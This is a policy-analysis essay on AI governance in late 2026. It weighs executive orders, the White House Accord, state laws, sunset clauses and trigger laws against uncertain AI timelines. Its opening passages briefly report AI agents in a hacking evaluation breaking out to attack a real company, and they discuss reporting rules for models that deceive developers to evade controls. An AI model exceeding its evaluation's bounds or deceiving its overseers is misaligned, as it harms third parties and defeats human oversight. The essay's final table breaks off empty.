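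Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law might not apply. Three of SB 53's categories of incident require harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agents may have used deception, or they may have used every available means without hiding anything. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so the attack on a real company probably fell outside its design. The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet, since the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

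Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often need a report to find out whether an incident was serious enough to report. Even if the law had applied, the company would have had to provide little more than the date and a short summary.

This gap resulted partly from compromise. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that caused harm. Pho reports that Scott Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. A campaigner who judged SB 53 only by whether it was in force would have counted it a success that summer, although it produced no report of the most prominent incident.

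The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only after the attack on Hugging Face, but by December it was planning formal proceedings. So a regulator can still investigate events that happened before its powers took effect. An investigation would come too late, though, if the first serious incident were also the disaster that the rule was meant to prevent.

Most of what the public learned came from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators, so a reporting duty would have added less than if OpenAI had stayed silent. But OpenAI's first account left out important details. Arnold and Llerena list questions it left unanswered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how long the company took to notice. They also warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, which gives them a reason to keep quiet next time. At a panel on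 the incidents, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory reporting and investigative powers to be in place before the next major incident.

Authorities responded by asking questions and planning stronger rules. California was still deciding how to implement SB 53 in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined its choices. We can't learn much from this about whether the rules would withstand pressure, because that summer neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties appear to have stopped a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.

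## Which quick and durable routes are open in the United States before 2029?

Until January 20, 2029, nearly every federal route to a new AI rule needs Donald Trump's agreement. Only he can sign an executive order, and he can veto any bill. His opponents won control of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026, but not enough seats to override a veto.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relies on race calls by the Associated Press. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44.

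| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 3, 2027 | The new Congress meets, and all unfinished bills lapse |
| November 7, 2028 | Voters elect a president, the whole House and a third of the Senate |
| January 3, 2029 | The next Congress meets |
| January 20, 2029 | A new president takes office |

If Trump signed an executive order in early 2027, no new president would be in office to revoke it for about two years. If the critical period were over by then, the order's usefulness would depend on whether Trump himself left it alone after signing it, and a later revocation would not matter.

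In the worked example, the order scored 0.40 with short weights. The score would fall to 0.30 if the next president were certain to revoke the order, and to 0.20 if Trump were half as likely to sign it. With long weights, revocation has the larger effect. Certain revocation would cut the score from 0.17 to 0.06, while halving the chance of a signature would cut it to 0.09.

Trump's willingness to sign an order on AI is hard to judge. On September 29, 2026, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026). But he had already changed his mind once that year. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he postponed signing an order on AI oversight in May, then signed another less than two weeks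 later. That order lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) notes that developers can decline to take part. The worked example's 60% chance of winning an order looks reasonable for a voluntary scheme like this, but is much too high for an order that would make companies do something they resist.

### The White House Accord

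The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is the quickest route to outside audits but also among the weakest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not adopt a common testing method and that the government does not appoint the auditor. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and will probably have considerable influence over what the auditor tests.

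On December 3, officials and the companies set dates for some of the commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also said they would "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

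If the companies keep to this, they will have auditors three months after signing. Biden's order took about as long to produce its first demands for safety tests, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. For someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, a weak audit that year may be worth more than a strong one in 2028.

A committee of each company's own board is responsible for making sure the company fixes the problems an auditor finds, according to Business Standard. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to force a fix or delay a release. Trump called the accord "morally binding", the Associated Press reports. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Supporters of a statute could therefore use 2027 to push for detailed audit standards that Congress could later copy. This would shorten the statute's lag because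 the auditors would already be working. But companies may cite the accord as a reason not to legislate.

### The order against state laws

Presidents can also use executive action to try to remove rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of these laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked for a draft bill that would override them.

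The order did not itself displace any state law, because a president can't do that alone. Courts can strike down a state law if it breaches the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, but not because it conflicts with a president's policy. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, so the government's lawyers have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

Opponents of a state AI law could argue that it regulates the whole country's trade. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how pigs are housed, even though farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork that Californians eat. A free speech argument might do better against laws that make companies publish information. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how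 they moderated certain kinds of content.

California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, eleven months after Trump signed the order. The order may have more effect on laws that states haven't passed yet, since legislators have to consider the cost of a lawsuit and the possible loss of federal money. The next president can revoke the order in January 2029.

### A president can reverse his own policy

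The survival figures for executive orders are based on the assumption that presidents keep their own orders. Trump's decisions on selling AI chips to China show that this assumption is unreliable.

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | Ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| Later in 2025 | H20 sales allowed in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
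| September 29, 2025 | Export restrictions extended to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Tighter |
| November 10, 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| December 8, 2025 | Sales of the more powerful H200 allowed in return for 25% | Looser |
| November 19, 2026 | Licences required for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Policy changed direction at least four times in under two years. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the reversal on the H20 and the terms for the H200. The affiliates rule lasted six weeks. The Commerce Department suspended it after Trump's trade talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping, which also led China to suspend limits on rare earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). Campaigners could easily overlook the risk that a president will trade away an AI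 rule for something unrelated to AI.

The H200 decision became a formal rule in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that officials would consider each application individually if it met certain conditions, including testing of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States. Until then, officials had refused applications by default.

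The November 2026 rule restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres abroad, but it did not ban H200 sales. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. The department filed the rule on November 16 and it took effect three days later, with public comments to follow. The rule also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, which the department had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

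The Trump administration can therefore impose binding rules within days when it wants to and has the legal power. It has done this for chips, but its rules for testing AI models are still voluntary.

Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards tighter chip controls since October 2022, despite the reversals. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who cares about how tight controls are on average over a decade. But if the critical period lasts a few months, the policy in force during those months matters more than the trend.

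Brief reversals can also have less effect than announced, because companies need time to use a new permission, just as they do to comply with a new requirement. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments.

If there is a 20% chance each year that Trump lifts an order he has signed, the chance that the order in the worked example is in force in mid-2028 falls from 0.60 to 0.43. With short weights, the break-even multiple falls from 3.8 to about 2.6. A statute has an advantage even before the next inauguration, because it also binds the president who signed it.

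### What can Congress pass?

Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Since 1789, Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten regular vetoes. To reach the 60-vote threshold that most bills face in the Senate, Democrats would need only four Republicans.

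Before the election, Trump said that if the Democrats won he would become "Mr. Veto", though NPR reports that he also expected to "make deals" eventually. Suppose a bill on AI developers has a 40% chance of passing both houses, Trump has a 30% chance of signing it, and Congress has a 10% chance of overriding him if he doesn't. The bill's chance of becoming law is

0.40 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.15

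These figures are invented, but they show how much a veto can matter. If Trump were certain to sign, the chance would be 40%. In the worked example, lowering the statute's chance from 25% to 15% raises the break-even multiple with short weights from 3.8 to about 6.4.

This favours seeking an executive order only if Trump would sign one. A president who would veto a duty to test models is unlikely to impose the same duty himself. If he were completely opposed, the order would have no chance, while the bill would still have a 4% chance of becoming law through an override. The veto therefore makes an order the better route only for rules that Trump would accept from his own officials but not from a Democratic Congress, or would accept only if he could later withdraw them.

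| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act | Set federal rules on AI, with definitions that refer to catastrophic risks | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | Set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models | In the House as H.R. 9925; its main sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China | Cleared for the annual defense bill |
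| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips | Cleared for the annual defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Cleared for the annual defense bill |

The US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* is the furthest from becoming law. It is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill, so nobody has voted on it. Its definition of "affiliate" covers companies under common control. Depending on how the draft's duties use that term, the definition could stop a developer from escaping them by moving a project into a subsidiary.

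The FRONTIER Act is closer to what people who worry about automated AI research want. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

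Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Losing his support would hurt the bill's chances, because it needs Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. If the stronger text halves the bill's chance of becoming law, it has to do twice as much good while in force to be worth including. Either version will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it first. If Trahan reintroduced the bill in January 2027 and it moved as fast as SB 53, it would take effect in about January 2028.

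Democrats have also not settled who will write AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority. Both parties show signs of interest, though. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members and a Republican among its three leaders. It plans to help write bills and to gather information quickly after an AI incident.

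Trump cannot veto a congressional investigation. From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, and the party has signalled that it will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A hearing places no lasting obligation on companies, and the power to hold one passes to the other party if it wins the majority. But a committee could get documents from a company in 2027, before most new laws could take effect, and anything the public learned would stay known.

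### Designs that trade durability for speed

The three chip bills avoided the usual obstacles because their supporters attached them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval the supporters needed agreed on December 3 to include the bills. Congress still had to pass the package, and Trump had to sign it.

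Must-pass bills are hard for a president to veto, because he has to reject everything else in them too. Trump vetoed the defense bill anyway in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. This time he may have less reason to object to the main chip provision, since he has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation more advanced than the H200, out of China.

Getting a measure into such a bill is the hard part. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got negotiators to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. The chip bills had more support in 2026, but legislators still softened the MATCH Act. An earlier text would have banned equipment makers from servicing restricted machines in China. The softened version lets them do so with permission, and requires officials to negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign companies.

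Reports differ on how long the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban would last. On December 1, Lau and colleagues described the updated version as permanent, but later that week Eastland gave a minimum of 18 months. If the ban began at the end of December 2026 and lasted only 18 months, it would end in late June 2028, the earliest arrival date in the worked example. An extra six months would matter a great deal to someone with short timelines.

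Congress must also pass 12 appropriations bills each year to fund the government. Supporters can use these bills to add a provision that stops an agency from spending money on something. The provision normally lasts only one year, but it can last much longer if renewing it becomes routine. In December 2014, Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical cannabis laws, and kept the ban in place for at least a decade.

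A sunset clause also shortens the time a law is in force in return for a better chance of passing. For example, a law that takes effect at the start of February 2027 with a three-year sunset would expire in early 2030.

| Forecast or scenario | Date | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Yes, except in January |
| Kokotajlo's April median: automated coder | Mid-2028 | Yes |
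| Mowshowitz: surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by this date | End of 2028 | Yes |
| Worked example: middle date | End of 2031 | No |
| AI Impacts survey: machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | No |

Halstead's August forecast gives a rough measure of how much the clause reduces the law's coverage. He gave a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030, and a three-year law would cover nearly all of that. Five more years would add 20 percentage points. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier, which makes the reduction smaller. But the critical period may start later than automated coding and continue for some time. If it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, the law would expire five months before the period ended.

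The same law can be scored with the worked example's 25% chance of winning and 3% yearly repeal risk.

| Version of the law | Score, short weights | Score, long weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Three-year sunset, 50% chance of permanent renewal | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Three-year sunset, no renewal | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With short weights and no renewal, supporters should accept the sunset if it raises the chance of winning from 25% to more than about 45%. With long weights, no increase would be enough, because even a law certain to pass would score only about 0.10. If the law had a 50% chance of renewal, the chance of winning would need to exceed only about 32% with short weights or 44% with long ones.

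Supporters of an expiring statute need both houses and the president to renew it, while opponents only have to block renewal. The vote on this law would come under the president who takes office in 2029. Supporters can still win. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 PATRIOT Act provisions that were due to expire, and it renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

Congress could also write an existing office into statute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing institute, already has staff and agreements with companies, so there would be almost no lag. S. 3952, a Senate bill, has a section on similar work, covering voluntary AI standards, evaluation tools and testbeds. An administration that already runs such an office has less reason to veto a law that keeps it than a law that creates new duties for companies.

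That protection has limits. In 2025, the Trump administration largely dismantled the US Agency for International Development, although the agency was established in statute and Congress had not abolished it. A hostile president could similarly remove an AI testing office's staff without formally closing it. A law would protect the office better if it also required the office to perform specific tests and funded them, though an administration might still refuse to spend the money.

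Another design is a law that takes effect when AI reaches a stated capability. Legislators who doubt that AI will soon automate AI research could vote for duties that apply only if it does. Companies would have less reason to fight a duty that might not affect them for years, and the law would not attract opponents in its early years.

State abortion bans are a precedent for this kind of trigger. Thirteen states had passed bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. When it did in June 2022, several took effect within days, although courts held up others. The court's ruling was public, but an AI company might be the only one to know that its model had crossed a threshold, and it would have a strong reason to dispute any finding that it had.

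An outside assessment of whether a company has reached the threshold might be too slow, since METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks and still left room for disagreement. Congress could reduce the problem by making companies report specific measurements, or by starting the duties on a fixed date unless an independent body certified that the threshold had not been reached. If the duties began only once an agency declared that the threshold had been met, an administration opposed to the law could keep them from starting by doing nothing.

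In the worked example, suppose a trigger law had the same 25% chance of passing Congress by December 2027 as the ordinary statute. It would beat the statute that starts in December 2029 if the trigger had at least a 47% chance of working in time with short weights, or 92% with long weights. A trigger is therefore most useful to people who fear that a fixed start date will be too late. People with long timelines should generally prefer the fixed date.

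### State laws as a middle route

State laws can take effect sooner than most federal statutes, as SB 53 did, and a president can neither veto nor revoke them. The elections also made more states promising places to pass AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which could affect how strictly those states enforce any AI laws they pass.

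Under the short-timeline weights, a state law that took one year to start would be worth as much as the order in the worked example if it had about a 45% chance of passing and the two were equally effective. That is a high chance for a demanding bill, but a plausible one in a state where one party controls the government. A law in one state can also affect a developer's work everywhere, since a company can hardly write a safety framework that covers only a model's Californian users.

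The main federal threat to state laws is preemption. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that Congress displaces the state law, in addition to the 3% repeal risk. For a state law with a 25% chance of passing, the score falls from 0.22 to 0.17 with short weights, and from 0.19 to 0.09 with long weights. The state route therefore suits people with short timelines better than those with long ones, which is surprising for a legislative route.

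A 10% risk is probably an overestimate for the next two years. In July 2025, while Republicans controlled both chambers, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The incoming Democratic majorities are unlikely to pass a moratorium on its own. But they might accept some preemption in exchange for federal duties on AI developers, and that bargain may be the most likely way to get Trump to sign those duties into law.

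Whether that bargain is worth accepting depends on which state laws it would displace. A federal minimum, as in Trahan's outline, would leave stronger state laws in place. A federal maximum would prevent states from demanding more. If its duties were no stronger than those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it would also add little to what the companies covered by those laws must already do.

Combining a federal maximum with a sunset clause is even riskier. Suppose a federal law is 20% more effective than the state laws it displaces, and its duties expire after three years while the preemption continues. If every year matters equally, losing the state laws cancels the entire gain about seven months after the duties expire. Supporters who accept a sunset on the duties should insist that the preemption end on the same day.

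## How should effort be divided when timelines are uncertain?

Preparing for an unlikely timeline can do more expected good than preparing for a likely one. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within two years. Suppose also that a month spent preparing for that case does five units of good if it happens, while a month spent preparing for later arrival does one unit if that happens. The expected good is 0.20 × 5 = 1 unit for the early case and 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 units for the later one, so the next month should go to the early case.

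The five and the one measure the work's leverage, which is everything in the value formula except the probability of each date. Leverage therefore depends on the policy as well as the date. For example, a statute that takes effect in December 2029 has no leverage if AI arrives in mid-2028, however dangerous that arrival is.

### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

People who favor putting more effort into short timelines usually give two reasons. If AI comes soon, few people will have prepared for it, so each person's work matters more. An *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from people, is also more likely in that case, so there is more risk to reduce.

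Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put the point about preparation into mathematical form. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that each doubling of the total work on it adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that anyone will have done by the deadline. An early deadline leaves less time for others to contribute, so x is small and each unit counts for more. He compared AI arriving within 20 years (S) with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L):

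value(S) / value(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work done in time. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate how the two cases compare on each. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. So although they thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely, their estimates implied that extra work on it was about three times as valuable.

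In a second model, work done today attracts more work later. This reversed the answer, making work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the "soon" case. In the first model, the ratio ranges from 0.12 using all the lowest estimates to about 150 using all the highest. He counted anything up to 2035 as "soon", which covers most of the dates people now argue about, so his reasoning is more useful today than his numbers.

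Forethought accepts both reasons for favouring short timelines, but argues that they leave out the advantages of more time. Effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety research, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would make it roughly two to six times as large, and its members would understand the problem better. But governments would also have had eight years to act, leaving less for any one group to do. Safety researchers would probably also have less influence over the leading AI projects than they do now.

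Forethought also points out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well:

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

Other work tries to improve the future if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing people from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the probability that AI doesn't take over, which Forethought thinks is higher on longer timelines.

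The two contributors who estimated the value of a future without a takeover each multiplied four probabilities: that power does not end up with fewer than 20 people, that no other catastrophe occurs, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people avoid serious errors in working out and combining what they want. For AI research automated in 2027, one contributor put these at 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which gives 0.21, compared with 0.27 for 2035. The future is worth 30–50% more on a 2035 timeline than on a 2027 one, mainly because a sudden acceleration is less likely to leave power with very few people. It is worth less on a 2045 timeline than on a 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence.

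Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good, and Forethought thinks some people could achieve that larger cut.

| Aim | Resource | Timelines with most leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce takeover risk | Work by experienced people who can start now | 2–10 years, towards the shorter end |
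| Reduce takeover risk | Money | 2–10 years, towards the longer end |
| Improve the future if there is no takeover | Either | 10 years or more |

Money achieves more on longer timelines because new organisations take time to build. If AI arrived in 2027, there would be a shortage of skilled people before a shortage of funds.

Forethought calls the note rough, and the similarity between the two contributors' ratios is weaker evidence than it appears, because their figures for 2027 differ about fivefold (0.21 and 0.044). This is largely because one contributor gave a 57% chance that people with good enough values would have influence, while the other gave 16%.

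For someone choosing between policies, lag matters much more than a difference of this size. If AI arrives in 2027, a lawyer who can draft an executive order this month may do some good, while a lobbyist for a law that takes effect in 2030 can do almost none.

### Which policies would people regret if AI came late?

Clark's *What if the timelines are correct?* separates "no regret" policies from those people may regret if AI arrives late. The first two columns below follow that division. The third is an estimate of what could be operating within two years of December 2026.

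| Policy | Regret if AI comes late? | Operating by December 2028? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent measurement and testing of AI | No | Yes, on a small scale |
| Government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy | No | Yes |
| Investment in chip factories and electricity | No | Some power, few new factories |
| More investment in security at AI companies | No | Partly |
| Security strict enough to make work there unpleasant | Possibly | Partly |
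| Compulsory testing before release | Possibly | Yes, if a state or an agency acts soon |
| Dramatic public warnings about specific misuses | Possibly | Yes |

Independent testing already exists, and the White House Accord should add outside auditors. The US Census Bureau has regularly surveyed businesses about their AI use since 2023, so it could expand its monitoring without a new programme. Companies can tighten access to their models within months, though defending those models against a foreign intelligence service would probably take years.

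Chip factories take longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Anyone who wants more time to prepare could also regret a policy that increased the supply of chips, because more computing power could speed up AI research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that, as a guess, ten times as much computing power would make that research about three times as fast.

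Two of Clark's four no-regret policies could be operating within two years, and security could be partly improved by then. But those two policies only provide information. An independent test may show that a model is dangerous when no one has the power to stop its release. Compulsory testing takes no longer to start than some of the no-regret policies, and would do more if AI came early.

A policy can be worth adopting even if people later regret it, just as insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. Suppose compulsory testing would prevent 30 units of harm if AI arrived within five years, but would waste the equivalent of 10 units if it arrived later. The testing would be worth requiring if the chance of early arrival were above 25%.

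Clark's division also gives a reason to choose a policy's legal form by how likely people are to regret the policy. If they may regret it, its supporters lose less by putting it in an executive order or a law that expires, unless it needs to resist pressure in the critical period. Supporters have little reason not to make a policy permanent when people are unlikely to regret it.

### Should campaigners wait for better evidence?

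Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, takes early superintelligence seriously but thinks most proposals for governing it are premature. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, he guessed that AI able to transform society would first appear between 2029 and 2035. But he wants to be much more confident in a forecast before recommending a costly policy than before letting it influence his own life.

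Ball worries most that early rules will lock in the assumptions of the people who wrote them. SB 1047 would have put thresholds for computing power into California law, and he thinks they were out of date before Newsom vetoed the bill. A rule might also address the wrong danger, such as AI systems escaping control when the real problem was that a few companies had too much power. For now, he defends a "no regrets" approach, which means taking steps that are useful whatever happens.

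Ball changes his mind when the evidence changes. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but said publicly that he would reconsider if models became able to reflect on their reasoning and correct it. OpenAI's o1 convinced him that they could, and he supported SB 53 in 2025.

This is an honest way to handle uncertainty, but it is slow. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and SB 53's duties began almost 16 months later. If the next warning sign comes less than 16 months before the critical period, a campaign that waits for it will probably finish too late. One reader of Ball's essay objected that inaction can also lock in a bad path. Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser, so waiting may make wise rules easier to identify but harder to pass.

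Ball's argument counts more against durable rules than quick ones, because mistakes in durable rules are harder to correct. It supports quick work that takes small steps officials can reverse. It also supports starting durable work now by drafting laws and training staff, but avoiding technical thresholds that will become outdated. Ball suggests regulating AI companies as a whole instead of individual models above a certain size.

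Kokotajlo worries, by contrast, that cautious steps achieve too little. He told Lawfare that incremental transparency laws are good but leave companies racing one another. In his group's scenario *AI 2040*, which recommends a path for governments, nothing important happens until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks it should have included serious domestic regulation before the deal, partly because that would make the deal easier to reach. If he is right, many easy wins would achieve little if timelines are short, and a measure that does five times as much good is a better goal even if it is a quarter as likely to succeed.

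Urgent campaigns can also damage later ones. Clark warned that people who dramatise a danger that doesn't appear may look like Chicken Little and make policymakers less responsive to the next warning. In *Broad Timelines*, philosopher Toby Ord observes that when a forecaster names a year, most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expected some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people had heard of the *AI 2027* scenario.

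This harm occurs when timelines are long, which is also when durable laws are most useful. In the worked example, suppose a campaign built around a 2028 deadline raises the chance of winning the order from 60% to 70%, but lowers the chance of winning the statute from 25% to 15% if 2028 passes uneventfully. The combined score of the two rules then rises by about 0.02 with short-timeline weights and falls by about 0.04 with long-timeline weights.

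Campaigners can avoid much of this by saying that AI *could* arrive by 2028 and that the country isn't ready, which remains true even if AI doesn't arrive by then. They can also argue from past events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason to require incident reports on any timeline.

### Why a mix usually beats a single bet

Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of siding with short or long timelines. Even Kokotajlo's forecast was broad when Ord wrote in March 2026. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the probability. Kokotajlo's timelines have shortened since then, but Ord's are much longer. In July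 2026, Ord told Wiblin that his median date was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and had at least doubled the pace of science.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a mix. If every dollar spent on quick policies did more expected good than the same dollar spent on durable ones, all the money should go to quick policies. The reason to divide it is that returns diminish. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, an extra dollar does good in proportion to a/x on quick policies and b/y on durable ones. Here x and y are the amounts that everyone has spent on each, and a and b are how much good each doubling of that spending does. The best division makes these equal:

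a/x = b/y, so x/y = a/b

If doubling quick work does three times as much good as doubling durable work, quick work should get three-quarters of everyone's combined spending. Suppose $9 million of a $10 million total already goes to quick work. Dividing each type of work's relative value by its current funding in millions gives 3/9 for quick work and 1/1 for durable work, so the next dollar does three times as much good on durable work. Even someone who believes quick work matters most should give that dollar to durable work.

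People and political access are also hard to redirect. A former Commerce Department lawyer may know which existing powers could support an AI order, but not how to win four Republican votes in the Senate. A group trusted by the Trump White House may get little help from the Democrats who will chair congressional committees from January 2027. Some access takes years to build. Forethought notes that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is useful mainly on timelines of 2035 or later, when those candidates have had time to rise to more powerful positions.

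Ord therefore told Wiblin that he favours a portfolio in which different people specialise in different timelines. He accepts that work on short timelines is more concrete, more neglected, and prepares for AI arriving when society is least ready, but he objects to everyone making the same bet. A small organisation may still do best to choose a single route, because dividing its effort might leave a campaign for a statute too weak to achieve anything.

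Slow work must also start before anyone knows whether there will be time for it. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out how the value of work depends on when people do it. The main reason to wait is *nearsightedness*. People can't see distant problems clearly, so work on the details may turn out to be useless. Ord thought that specific research could be worth less than a tenth as much if done too early. The reasons to start early are to correct a mistaken course, improve one's own abilities, attract more people and money, and allow for *serial depth*, meaning that some tasks have stages that people must finish in order.

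A law on AI developers has a lot of serial depth. Legislators have to agree on a text before an agency can write detailed rules, and the agency has to write them before companies can comply. More money can improve each stage, but the stages still have to happen in order. Nearsightedness is also a problem, since a detailed text written in 2026 may not fit the AI of 2035. Allies in Congress, trained staff and good relations with agencies are safer early investments because a campaign can use them for whichever law it eventually needs.

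In the worked example, seeking quick wins first and a statute later can bring the statute too late. Suppose AI hasn't arrived by January 2029. Someone with short weights should then see a 60% chance that it arrives at the end of 2031 and a 40% chance that it arrives at the end of 2041, and would want the statute. But if the campaign began only then, a three-year lag would bring the statute into force in January 2032, just after the more likely arrival date.

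The chance that a slow project will finish too late is often a weaker objection than it seems. Ord considered writing a book that would take about five years to have its full effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book kept about 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its full effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. The deduction is larger for people with shorter timelines than his. If AI has a 70% chance of arriving before a law takes effect, the law keeps only 30% of its value. To be the better choice, it would have to be more than three times as good as a quick alternative that would certainly be ready.

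### A procedure for dividing effort

A campaign or funder can make these judgements explicit in five steps.

1. **List the candidate policies.** Include at least one that could start within months, one that would be hard to repeal and one that builds skills or institutions.
2. **Estimate lag and survival** for several possible arrival dates.
3. **Weight by timeline and leverage**, as in the value formula.
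4. **Fund the best next step.** Ask how much the next sum of money would raise the chance of success, not how good the whole policy is. An excellent bill that will pass anyway doesn't need the money.
5. **Revise the estimates** when forecasts or governments change.

The following example uses invented numbers and the worked example's three arrival dates. A funder has $1 million and three options:

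- **Audit standards** would give the White House Accord's signatories a common set of tests. They could start within months, but companies could abandon them.
- **An audit statute** would make the audits compulsory. It has the same start date and repeal risk as the statute in the worked example.
- **Evaluator training** would prepare people to test AI models. Only a few would be ready by mid-2028, and their skills would be largely out of date by 2041.

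| | Audit standards | Audit statute | Evaluator training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
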